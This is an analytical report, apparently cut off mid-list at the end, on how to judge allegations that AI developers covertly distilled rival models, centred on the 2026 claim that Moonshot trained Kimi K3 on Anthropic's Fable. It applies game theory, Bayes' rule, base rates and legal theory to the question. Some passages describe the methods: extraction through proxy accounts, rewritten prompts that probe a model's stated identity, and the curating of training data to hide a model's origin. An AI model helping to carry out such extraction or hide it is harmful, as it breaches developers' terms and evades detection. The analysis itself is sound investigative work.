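# How to judge whether a particular AI developer used an undisclosed technique that its rivals could also have used

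## What an attribution claims

In this report, an attribution is an outsider's claim that a named AI developer used a particular technique without disclosing it. The outsider may be a competitor, a government, a journalist or an independent researcher. Such claims are hard to judge when the developer's rivals could have used the same technique and had the same reasons to, because most of what makes the claim plausible about one company also makes it plausible about the others. A prominent case is the 2026 dispute over whether the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude, the model family of the American company Anthropic.

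### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, though one Moonshot employee gave the date as 15 July and a Reuters report gave it as Friday 17 July. The launch page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), is undated but gives some of its benchmark scores as current on 16 July, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* traces the same date to the company's blog index and its official post on X. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It is open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters so that outsiders can run and examine them. Moonshot conceded that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Moonshot released the full weights and a technical report on 27 July, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class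 Model* (2026).

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model". K3's weights were released five days later. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, his post also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching quickly between several methods of access to avoid detection. Kratsios published no logs, test results or documents to support these claims. The Reuters report in The Standard, *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, records that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklisting, and that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the charge "entirely unfounded".

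Moonshot did not immediately answer Reuters, but one of its employees, Randy Xian, replied on X the next day. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him as saying that Fable had gone public on 1 July, which would have left Moonshot fifteen days to train a new frontier model. Some people had used Fable earlier, however. Business Standard reports that Anthropic disabled access to it worldwide after the US Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June. Several researchers objected that the officials had offered no evidence, although a screenshot of K3 calling itself Claude was already circulating.

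In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named Moonshot and five other Chinese companies. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the advisory accuses them of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since 2024. Anthropic then published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which attributes more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Moonshot. It describes the company forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude and saving at least some of the answers for training. The report breaks down the forwarded requests for only one ten-day episode, in which the vast majority went to Opus, a less capable line of models than Fable. Its account of Moonshot's conduct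 mentions neither Fable nor K3. Moonshot declined to comment, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, and China's Commerce Ministry had recently said that such accusations had no factual or legal basis.

### Distillation and other undisclosed means

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer sends a large number of prompts to the teacher and saves the answers. It then trains the student on these pairs, adjusting the student's parameters so that the teacher's answer to each prompt becomes more probable, token by token. This requires neither the teacher's parameters nor its source code. Much of the difficult learning already took place when the teacher was trained, so the student needs far less computing power to reach a competitive level.

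Most large developers distil their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the February post in which the company accused Moonshot and two others, calls the method widely used and legitimate, and notes that frontier laboratories routinely distil their models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. According to Business Standard, Meta has done so with Llama and Google with its compact Gemini and Gemma models. Kratsios also approved of legitimate distillation in the post that accused Moonshot. Developers also use other companies' open-weight models to train their own. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

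Anthropic objects to something narrower, illicit distillation, which it defines as a covert, unauthorised, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them in another. Readers therefore learn little from the claim that K3 "is distilled" unless they also know which teacher model was used, with whose permission, and to what extent. The claim would be true, and unremarkable, if Moonshot had trained K3 on answers from its own older models.

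A developer can secretly improve a model, or make it look better, in other ways. It can train on a benchmark's test questions or close imitations of them, so that the score rises more than the model's ability does. It can use a stronger unreleased model for work on training data or engineering. Moonshot openly reports that an early version of K3 did most of its team's kernel optimization (the tuning of low-level programs that run on AI chips). A developer can also copy a rival's code, from a leak or through an employee who changes jobs, or train on chips that export rules bar it from obtaining. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using restricted chips, alleging that it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used such chips in Thailand.

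### Why rivals adopt the same technique and keep quiet

Competition gives developers similar reasons to use such techniques. Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 10 units. With equally good models, they take 5 each. If only one distils a stronger model, it takes 8 and leaves its rival 2. Distilling costs 1 unit, which covers accounts, staff time and the risk of exposure. If both distil, their models are equal again and each gets 4 after the cost. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

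| | B refrains | B distils |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| A distils | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

A does better by distilling whether B refrains (7 against 5) or distils (4 against 2). B faces the same payoffs, so both distil and end up with 4 each, although both would prefer the 5 they would get if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. More generally, let *g* be the share of the market that the technique shifts to a lone user and *c* its cost. If the other developer refrains, using the technique yields 5 + *g* − *c* instead of 5. If the other developer uses it, using it too yields 5 − *c* instead of 5 − *g*. In both cases, using the technique is better when *g* is greater than *c*. In the table, *g* is 3 and *c* is 1.

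The same arithmetic explains why a developer would keep the technique secret. A developer that announced it had distilled a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms would probably lose its accounts, invite sanctions or a lawsuit, and show other rivals what works. Suppose these consequences reduce its payoff by 3 units. The payoff would then fall from 7 to 4 if it were the only user, and from 4 to 1 if its rival used the technique too. In both cases it would have done better to refrain, so on these numbers no developer uses the technique and admits it. A developer that did refrain can't easily prove it. Alibaba, which Anthropic also accused, has said that it does not train its models on the outputs of proprietary ones, but a company that did would say the same.

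The numbers are invented, and the most doubtful assumption is that they are the same for both developers. A company whose own models lead the field has little to learn from a weaker teacher, so its *g* is small. A company that depends on American customers or chips has more to lose from exposure, and threats like Bessent's are attempts to raise *c*. Developers that expect to compete for years might also sustain restraint by retaliating against any that use the technique, but concealment prevents them from seeing what the others are doing. The table gives reason to expect the practice to be common among developers that are behind and can access a better model, but it cannot identify which of them used the technique.

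### Four claims in one sentence

"Moonshot distilled Fable for K3" looks like a single claim. In argument, people use sentences like it to assert up to four:

- Access: the developer could use the technique.
- Use: it did use it.
- Contribution: it gained from using it.
- Difference: it differed from its rivals in this.

K3 shows how each claim can be true while the next is false. Anthropic does not sell its services in China, but its September findings describe proxy services that open accounts under false identities and pass requests through, and they connect a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts to Moonshot's forwarding of customer requests. It is therefore easy to believe that Moonshot had access to Claude in general. But Moonshot might have reached Fable and trained nothing on its answers, or used them only for a model that will come after K3. A claim of use has to name both the teacher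 model and the student model. If Moonshot saved answers from Opus and trained some Kimi model on them, as Anthropic reports, K3's training data is more likely to contain text from Claude. That would not establish that any of the text came from Fable, the model Kratsios named.

Even if a developer used the technique, it may have contributed little to the model. If Fable's answers did enter K3's training data, they could have been a small part of it, or have taught the model things it would have learned anyway. Moonshot AI puts K3's scaling efficiency, roughly the capability it gets from a given amount of computing, at about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, and credits changes to the architecture together with "refined training and data recipes". Because the figure combines the effects of architecture and data, it is compatible with a large contribution from another developer's model or with none.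 Willison (2026) points out in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* that K3 is also more than twice the size of its one-trillion-parameter predecessor, Kimi K2.6. Size alone would account for some of the improvement.

Distillation may have helped K3 and its competitors equally. Anthropic attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot and over 151 million to Alibaba in the same three months, and another 12.1 million to DeepSeek in fourteen days of July. These counts are a poor measure of benefit, since some of the traffic went to tasks such as grading answers or writing code, but they suggest that Moonshot was not alone. If the Chinese developers all gained about equally, distillation might help explain why they are close behind the American leaders as a group, but it would not explain why K3 outscored the other Chinese models. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test,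 Moonshot reports 67.5 for K3 and 46.2 for GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, which Anthropic also accuses of distilling Claude. If GLM-5.2 also learned from Claude, the 21-point gap must have come from something else, or from Moonshot having distilled more or better.

Someone who asserts all four claims could be wrong about any of them. Suppose an imaginary developer has a 95 percent probability of access, 80 percent of use given access, 60 percent of contribution given use, and 30 percent of a difference from its rivals given all of that. The probability that all four claims are true is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 14 percent, even though each of the first three probabilities is above 50 percent.

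### Weighing evidence with Bayes' rule

When a developer does not say whether it used a technique, the evidence is nearly always indirect, and readers have to judge how far each piece should move their estimate. That estimate starts from the base rate, which is the share of comparable developers that use the technique. If 40 out of 100 comparable developers use it, the odds of use for a developer about which nothing else is known are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3.

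Now an investigator tests the developer's model for traces of the teacher, and the result is positive. Past trials show that the test comes out positive for 60 percent of models whose developers used the technique and for 10 percent of models whose developers did not. The likelihood ratio states how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the developer used the technique than if it did not. Here it is 60 divided by 10, or 6. Bayes' rule in its odds form combines the two numbers:

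prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

Multiplying the prior odds of two thirds by 6 gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of use, a probability of 80 percent. Counting developers gives the same answer. Of the 40 that used the technique, 24 test positive, and of the 60 that did not, 6 do, so 24 of the 30 positives are correct. The result depends heavily on the base rate. With a base rate of 5 percent, the prior odds are 1 to 19, and the same positive test raises them to 6 to 19, a probability of only 24 percent.

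The rule also shows why some evidence that sounds incriminating has no weight. If every developer in the group could have used the technique, this developer's ability to use it is equally probable whether or not it did so. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. A denial also has a ratio of 1 if users and non-users of the technique would issue it equally often.

All of this concerns whether the developer used the technique. Measuring how much the technique contributed also requires knowing what the developer would have achieved without it. Suppose the developer in the example did use it, and its model scores 70 on a benchmark but would otherwise have scored 66. The technique then contributed 4 points. Nobody observes the 66, so an investigator has to estimate it, for example from similar models trained with and without the teacher's outputs. If a rival's model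 scores 62 and also gained 4 points from the technique, the two would have scored 66 and 58 without it, and the first developer would still have led by 8 points.

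## Estimating how common the practice is

The worked example in the last section assumed a base rate of 40 percent. In a real dispute, an investigator has to estimate that rate, often starting from a remark such as "everyone does it". To turn the remark into a percentage, the investigator must decide which developers count as "everyone" and what counts as "doing it".

### Choosing the reference class

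A reference class is the group of developers from which an investigator calculates a base rate. Moonshot belongs to several reference classes because it is a frontier developer, publishes its models' weights, has a limited supply of advanced chips under American export rules, and has a record of earlier models. The table uses invented counts for a developer of this kind. Its last column applies the positive test result from the earlier example, which had a likelihood ratio of 6.

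| Reference class | Size | Users | Base rate | After a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | 20 | 8 | 40% | 80% |
| Open-weight developers | 10 | 6 | 60% | 90% |
| Developers short of chips | 5 | 4 | 80% | 96% |
| The developer's own earlier models | 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

The evidence about the developer is the same in every row, but the answer ranges from 80 percent to certainty. An accuser will prefer the lower rows, and a defender will prefer the top one.

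A narrower class is better when the feature that defines it affects the decision to use the technique. Distillation saves computing power, so a developer short of chips gains more from it than one with plenty, and it makes sense to count such developers separately. It is less clear whether to separate open-weight developers, because most are behind the leaders and have more to learn from them, but they also let outsiders inspect their models, which raises the risk of exposure. A developer's own earlier models share its staff, data and habits, and would be the best guide if outsiders knew how it had trained them. For Moonshot, the evidence about how it trained earlier models consists largely of Anthropic's accusations.

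Narrow classes are also small, so a single case can change the base rate a lot. If one more of the five developers short of chips had used the technique, the base rate would rise from 80 to 100 percent, while one more among the twenty frontier developers would raise it only from 40 to 45 percent. Similarly, a developer's use of the technique in both of its earlier models doesn't make it certain that it used the technique in a third. An investigator can avoid picking a class to suit a conclusion by choosing one before looking at the evidence about the developer, or by giving the result for each plausible class.

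The definition of the technique affects the estimate just as much. Web pages now contain a lot of chatbot-written text, so almost any developer that trains on web text trains on some of a rival's outputs. If that counts as distillation, the base rate is close to 100 percent and is of little use. The share of developers that deliberately collect a rival's answers against its terms must be lower, and the share that do so from one named teacher for one named student is lower still. If 60 percent of open-weight developers distil some proprietary model without permission, and a third of those use the alleged teacher for the student in question, the base rate for the accusation is 20 percent. Someone who defends the claim that Moonshot distilled Fable for K3 by saying that most Chinese developers distil American models is using the broader rate instead of the rate for that specific teacher and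 student.

### Elon Musk's testimony

The most direct public statement about how common the practice is came from Elon Musk. On 30 April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer questioned him in his lawsuit against the company, and he admitted that his own AI company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026).

Reports of Musk's exact words differ. TechRound, citing The New York Times, quotes him as answering "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies" and then saying that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its models. The Sun Daily's *Musk admits OpenAI used to train xAI models* (2026), a report from the German news agency dpa, gives these answers as "generally all the AI companies do" and "Partially". TechRound also quotes a later remark reported by Reuters: "It is standard practice to use other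 AIs to validate your AI."

Musk's admission about xAI deserves a lot of weight because he was under oath, he was describing his own company, and the answer hurt him, since OpenAI's terms forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs. But The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million* notes that the extent of xAI's use remains unclear. "Partly" could mean a few thousand answers or a large part of the training data.

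His remark about the rest of the industry is much weaker evidence. A witness who has to admit to a practice has a motive to call it normal, and he doesn't name another company or explain how he knew in any of these reports. "Generally" might mean 60 percent of developers or nearly all of them, and dpa's version, which includes the word "all", would support a higher figure than the Times's. Validating a model is also different from training one, because a developer can have a rival's model grade its own model's answers without training on the rival's text.

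The testimony does bear on the choice of reference class, because xAI is an American company that can legally buy Nvidia's best chips. At least one developer outside the group that is short of chips has therefore used the technique. Semafor describes distillation as common but "less and less accepted". If developers have given it up in response, a rate estimated from older models will be too high for new ones. If they have only become more careful to hide it, the visible rate has fallen but the true rate hasn't changed.

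### Measuring similarity across models

Researchers can also look for signs of distillation in many models at once. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied two tests to well-known models of the time. The first looks for models that misstate their own identity. Starting from 50 prompts, a program repeatedly rewrites questions such as "Which team or company developed you?" to get around the model's training about itself. Another model then checks the answers against the known facts. The strict version of the test counts only answers in which the model claims to be another known system. DeepSeek-V3 gave such answers in 25 percent of attempts. DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus had the most suspicious results, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost no such answers.

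The second test measures how closely a model's answers resemble those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A judge model compares their style, logical structure and content on three sets of prompts and scores the similarity from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (very similar). Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 3.63, Doubao 3.72, Claude 3.74, Google's Gemini 3.88 and Mistral Large 3.90. GLM-4-Plus and Microsoft's Phi-4 both averaged 4.05, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Qwen-Max 4.17. An earlier version of GPT-4o averaged only 4.24. Lee and colleagues conclude that most well-known models show a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini as exceptions.

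The base rate estimated from these scores depends on the threshold for counting a developer as a user of the technique, and the scores provide no basis for choosing one. The similarity test covers nine developers besides OpenAI. With a threshold of 4.1, two of the nine count as users (22 percent). A threshold of 4.0 gives four (44 percent), and one of 3.85 gives six (67 percent).

Models whose training is public knowledge show how unreliable any similarity threshold would be. DeepSeek has openly distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models. Lee and colleagues compared six of these with R1 on a set of mathematics problems, and the similarity scores ranged from 3.24 to 3.78. On the same problems, Claude scored 4.11 against GPT-4o, although Lee and colleagues place Claude among the least distilled models. The comparison is imperfect because the two reference models differ, but a threshold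 low enough to flag the models known to be distilled from R1 would also flag Claude. The score does respond to training on a teacher's answers. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model on their evaluation data, its similarity on one set of prompts rose from 3.55 after the first round to 4.22 after the third. But models can also resemble each other because they learned from the same public text, or because there are few ways to write a good answer to a mathematics problem.

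The identity test errs mainly by missing developers that used distillation. Microsoft built Phi-4 largely on outputs of OpenAI's models, yet when Phi-4 was pressed, most of its answers named Microsoft as its developer, alone or with OpenAI, and the test did not count those answers. Lee and colleagues infer that its developers had curated the data about its identity. Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect. The base version of the largest Qwen 2.5 model, not yet trained to follow instructions, gave a false identity in 21 percent of attempts, and the finished version never did. For the larger Llama 3.1 model, the rate fell from 29 to 8 percent. A high score does not prove deliberate distillation either, because web text full of chatbot answers can also teach a model to identify itself as GPT.

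### Why a hidden practice looks rarer than it is

An investigator who knows a test's error rates can correct for them. Let *u* be the share of developers that use the technique, *s* the share of users that the test catches, and *f* its false positive rate, the share of non-users that it wrongly flags. The share of developers that test positive is then

*us* + (1 − *u*)*f*

and solving for *u* gives

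*u* = (share testing positive − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The test in the earlier example caught 60 percent of users and wrongly flagged 10 percent of non-users. If 30 percent of developers test positive, the true share is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 40 percent. If developers have learned to clean their data and the test catches only 40 percent of users, the same 30 percent of positives implies that 67 percent of developers use the technique. If the test catches only 30 percent of users, it implies that all developers do. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the catch rate, *s*, which is very hard to measure for a hidden practice because users that evade a test do not usually reveal themselves later.

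Doping in sport is a useful comparison because researchers have measured both the rate of positive tests and the rate of anonymous admissions. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey of athletes at two events in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. Each athlete thought of a person whose birthday they knew, and the birthday determined which of two questions they answered, so only the athlete knew which question a "yes" referred to. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether that person was born in the first half of the year. If it fell later in the month, the athlete answered whether they themselves had knowingly doped in the past twelve months.

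The method, called randomised response, protects each individual but still allows an estimate for the group. Suppose 900 athletes take part and 450 answer "yes". About a third of the 900, or 300, will have had the harmless question, and about half of those, or 150, will have answered "yes". The other 300 "yes" answers came from the 600 athletes who had the doping question, so about 50 percent of those 600 doped.

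In the real survey, an estimated 43.6 percent of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1 percent at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* gives the number of participants as 2,167 and compares these estimates with the official tests at the same events, where 0.5 and 3.6 percent of results were positive. The survey estimates are about 87 and 16 times as high, partly because the survey covered a whole year, while many substances leave the body much sooner. After allowing for athletes who guessed or ignored the instructions, the researchers put the minimum at 30 and 45 percent.

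These figures are disputed. In *Hidden figures*, Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) analysed a second survey from the same events and estimated doping rates of 21.2 percent at the World Championships and 10.6 percent at the Pan-Arab Games. In that survey, athletes read four harmless statements and one about doping, counted in their heads how many were true, and reported only the total. Ulrich and colleagues reply that the same analysis puts the use of dietary supplements at 8.6 percent, while other studies of elite athletes find about 70 percent. They suspect that athletes lost count. A model that allows for this fits the answers about as well and gives doping rates of at least 36.7 and 39.9 percent respectively. The reply seems strong to me, given the supplement figure, but the conclusion about testing does not depend on it, because even the lowest estimates are about 42 times the rate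 of positive tests at the World Championships and 3 times the rate at the Pan-Arab Games.

The choice of reference class matters in sport too. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* cites a survey of about 3,000 triathletes that also used indirect questions and put the rate of physical doping at 13.0 percent. Applying that rate to finalists at a World Championships, or the finalists' rate to the triathletes, would probably give an estimate that is far off.

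These ratios don't carry over to AI, where the tests and incentives are different, but they show that a practice can be common even when it is rarely detected. Researchers could in principle survey one engineer at each AI developer about distillation in the same way, but there are far fewer AI developers than athletes, so the estimate would be imprecise. With twenty developers, the random assignment of questions alone would give it a standard error of 12.5 percentage points.

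### Why suspects make a poor sample

Another bias pushes the estimate up, because investigators look hardest at developers they already suspect and then publish the cases in which they found something. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused three developers in February 2026, all of them Chinese. A list of accused companies gives only the numerator of the rate. The denominator should also include every developer that the investigator examined and cleared, and the list provides no information about those that nobody examined.

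American anti-doping officials face a version of this problem. They test athletes most often in the sports they rate as high-risk, yet *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* found that self-reported doping did not vary with the rating. If doping is equally common across sports, the heavily tested ones will still produce more positive results per athlete and appear to have more doping. The paper suggests that heavier testing may have deterred athletes who would otherwise have doped, in which case the officials' ratings could have been right originally.

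A small calculation shows how much selection matters. Let *u* again be the unknown share of users in the industry. Before examining any developer, an investigator can describe the uncertainty about *u* with a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, which has a mean of *a* / (*a* + *b*). Under Beta(2,2), the mean is 50 percent, and shares near it are more probable than shares near 0 or 100 percent. The investigator then adds 1 to *a* for each examined developer that proves to be a user and 1 to *b* for each that does not.

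Suppose the investigator picks three developers at random and finds that all three use the technique. Beta(2,2) becomes Beta(5,2), and the estimated share of users rises from 50 percent to 5/7, or about 71 percent. That is also the probability that a fourth, unexamined developer uses the technique. The first three findings are evidence about the fourth because adoption is correlated, since the developers face the same competition and the investigator does not know how strongly it pushes them. If the investigator had known from the start that the share was exactly 50 percent, the fourth developer's probability would have stayed at 50 percent. Three cases still leave a lot of doubt, as the middle 90 percent of the Beta(5,2) distribution runs from 42 to 94 percent. The same rule makes the estimates for small classes in the first table less extreme. If two out of two earlier models used the technique,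 Beta(2,2) becomes Beta(4,2), and the estimate is 67 percent instead of 100.

Now suppose the investigator chose the three on suspicion, and that suspicion is partly accurate, so that any given user is *k* times as likely to be chosen as any given non-user. The probability that a chosen developer is a user is no longer *u* but

*ku* / (*ku* + 1 − *u*)

With *k* = 4 and only 30 percent users in the industry, each chosen developer has a 63 percent probability of being a user, and all three are users 25 percent of the time. With random choice, that would happen less than 3 percent of the time. Finding three users out of three is therefore much weaker evidence against the practice being rare than it would be with random choice. The estimates below again start from Beta(2,2) and assume an industry large enough that each choice barely affects the next.

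| How much likelier a user is to be chosen | Estimated share after three users out of three |
|---|---|
| Equally likely (random choice) | 71% |
| 4 times | 62% |
| 10 times | 57% |
| Only users are ever chosen | 50% |

In the last row, the investigator would have found three users however common the practice was, so the findings do not change the estimate. The calculation also assumes that all three are proven users. If they have only been accused, the estimate should change less, because some of the accusations may be wrong. The final estimate applies equally to every developer not yet examined, so it gives no reason to suspect one of them more than another.

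### How often rivals get there on their own

Accusers often argue that a rival must have copied because it matched a leading model within months. The strength of this evidence depends on a second base rate, the share of developers that would have caught up just as quickly without the technique. Suppose 80 percent of developers that use the technique catch up within six months. If 40 percent of developers that don't use it also catch up in that time, catching up has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the probability that a developer used the technique from 50 percent to 67 percent. If only 10 percent do, the ratio is 8 and the probability rises to 89 percent.

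Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer. OpenAI released a preview of the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024 and the full version in December. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when very few such models existed, according to Nolan (2025) in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*. Google, Alibaba and Zhipu also had reasoning models by the time Lee and colleagues made their comparisons in 2025. At least four rivals had therefore developed the same kind of model within months.

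The four may not all be independent, because R1 itself came under suspicion. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but gave no details. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, though Nolan notes that the step-by-step answers it did show might have been enough to help train a rival.

The similarity scores do not settle the matter. On mathematics problems, DeepSeek's R1 scored 4.68 against o1-preview, level with OpenAI's own o1-mini. Google's reasoning model scored 4.43, Zhipu's 4.02 and Alibaba's 3.85. But OpenAI's full version of o1, the successor to o1-preview, scored only 4.50, lower than R1, so the measure must reflect more than descent.

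So the number of independent arrivals among these four could be from none to four. Deciding whether to count R1 as independent requires assuming that DeepSeek is either innocent or guilty. A proper base rate would also include developers that tried and failed to build a reasoning model in those months, but developers rarely announce their failures. Independence is a matter of degree, because once OpenAI had announced that the approach worked, rivals knew which direction to search in, even if they never trained on its model's answers.

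The speed argument has another weakness for K3, which is that the interval may be too short for copying. Randy Xian raised this objection, since K3 appeared little more than two weeks after Fable's public release. Punto Informatico quotes Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute as saying that he did not believe distillation alone could produce so strong a model so soon after Fable, and that Americans underestimate the technical skill of the Chinese teams. If K3's training was mostly finished by July, its closeness to Fable reflects work that Moonshot did before Fable was public, perhaps with the help of older Claude models. Copying would be more feasible if Moonshot had early access through somebody who used Fable before the June restrictions. Without evidence of such access, K3's quick arrival is about as likely with distillation from Fable as without it, so a likelihood ratio near 1 is more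 reasonable than 8.

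## Why equal access does not single out one developer

Speed does little to show that Moonshot distilled Fable, and opportunity and motive do not set Moonshot apart from other developers. Moonshot could reach Claude through proxy services, and it had something to learn from the American leaders because it was behind them. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai were behind too, and Anthropic's accusations imply that they could also reach Claude.

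A developer that had access to Claude is more likely to have distilled it than one that did not. But if two developers both had access and had the same motive, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so access and motive raise suspicion of both without distinguishing them.

An investigator can also count access twice. Suppose the investigator estimates a base rate of 40 percent from developers that all had access to the technique and a motive to use it. That rate already reflects access and motive, so raising it because the accused developer had both would be an error.

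### Four developers with the same opportunity

Suppose four developers have the same access and motive, and each has a 50 percent chance of having used the technique, independently of the others. The probability that all four refrained is 0.5⁴, or 1/16, so the probability that at least one used it is 15/16, or about 94 percent. An outsider can be almost sure that at least one of them used the technique, but the probability for any named developer is still 50 percent.

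Proof that at least one of the four developers used the technique hardly changes the probability that a named developer did. If a leaked document shows this without indicating which one, the probability rises from 50 percent to 0.5 / 0.9375, or 53 percent. Learning exactly how many developers used the technique can change the probability more, and can even lower it.

| Developers that used the technique | Probability of that number | Probability for a named developer, given that number |
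|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 38% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 6% | 100% |

If exactly one of the four developers used the technique, the probability that it was any particular one is 25 percent, so an accuser who picks one will be wrong three times out of four. In general, if *k* out of *n* developers used the technique and the evidence applies equally to all of them, the probability for each is *k* / *n*.

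Stronger evidence of general access does not help single out one developer. Suppose cheap proxy services appear and raise the chance that each of the four developers used the technique from 50 to 80 percent. The probability that at least one used it is now 99.8 percent. But if exactly one did, the probability for each is still 25 percent.

Only some of these numbers depend on the assumption that developers choose independently. Developers respond to the same competition, so their choices are correlated. In the extreme case, either all four use the technique or none does, with a 50 percent chance of each. The probability that at least one developer used it then falls from 94 to 50 percent, while the probability that a particular developer used it stays at 50 percent.

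Only evidence that differs between the developers can single one out. The test in the earlier example is positive for 60 percent of developers that used the technique and 10 percent of those that didn't. If exactly one of the four used it and A tests positive, the odds that it was A rise from 1:3 to 6:3, a probability of 67 percent. If the other three then test negative, the probability for A rises to 82 percent. If all four test positive, it returns to 25 percent, because a result they all share, like access they all share, doesn't distinguish between them. An accuser who tests only the suspect can't know whether the rivals would also test positive.

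### When every rival used the technique

If every developer used the technique, that limits how much of one model's lead it can explain, even if they all admit to using it. In the first section's example, two models scored 70 and 62, and each had gained 4 points from the technique, so it explained none of the 8-point lead.

The exception is when one developer used the technique on a larger scale or with more skill. Suppose instead that the first developer gained 9 points because it collected more answers or filtered them better, while the second still gained 4. Without the technique they would have scored 61 and 58 instead of 70 and 62, so the difference in how they used it accounts for 5 of the 8 points between them.

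Anthropic attributes more than six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot, so its counts give no reason to think that the number of exchanges put Moonshot ahead of the other Chinese developers. An accuser would have to argue that Moonshot chose better prompts or trained on the answers more effectively. That is possible, but K3's lead would then be partly a result of Moonshot's own engineering, as the company says it is.

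### The dispute over statistical evidence

An accuser can also drop the comparison with rivals and argue from the base rate alone. If four in five developers distil, the probability that a named developer does so is 80 percent. Civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely than not. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about whether such evidence is enough.

One of the cases they discuss most is *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc*, decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in 1945. At about one in the morning, a woman driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, swerved into a parked car to avoid an oncoming bus, which she could not identify. The defendant, Rapid Transit, held the only franchise for a bus line on that street, and its timetable had a bus leaving at 12:45 a.m. on a half-hour run. The judges held that this was too little evidence to put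 before a jury, because a private or chartered bus could also have used the street. They accepted that the "mathematical chances" perhaps somewhat favoured her claim, but they required evidence that could produce an actual belief in it. Similarly, they said, the fact that most of a year's new cars were coloured would not justify a finding that an undescribed new car was coloured.

The opinion contains no market shares. Later writers added them to create the puzzle known as Blue Bus. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two versions. In one, a witness who is right about 70 percent of the time identifies the bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, nobody saw whose bus it was, but the company owns 70 percent of the buses in the area. The chance of error is 30 percent in both, yet courts readily rely on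 the witness and typically reject the market share. Ross notes that psychologists have found the same reluctance in people who are not philosophers.

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagined a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can tell who climbed the fence. In Cohen's later restatement, the management picks one person at random and sues for the price of admission. The probability that this person did not pay is 0.501, so the management should win if the civil standard is read purely mathematically. Cohen considered this plainly unjust and concluded that legal proof does not use the ordinary mathematical concept of probability. The management could use the same argument to win against every other spectator, including the 499 who paid.

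The claim that four in five developers distil is more like the rodeo case than the bus case. Blue Bus's 70 percent at least distinguishes it from a competitor with 30 percent, whereas at the rodeo the probability is the same for everyone. Likewise, if 16 out of 20 developers distil, the base rate implies an 80 percent probability for each of the 20, including the four that don't.

#### Thomson's causal link

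Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, argues that what people miss in these cases is a causal connection between the evidence and the defendant's act. She imagines a driver injured because of a taxi whose colour she could not see, in a town where Red Cab operates six out of ten taxis. Red Cab's share of the taxis neither caused the accident nor resulted from it. Thomson describes three kinds of evidence that would have the right connection:

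- A witness reports that the taxi looked red. If it was red, its colour explains the report.
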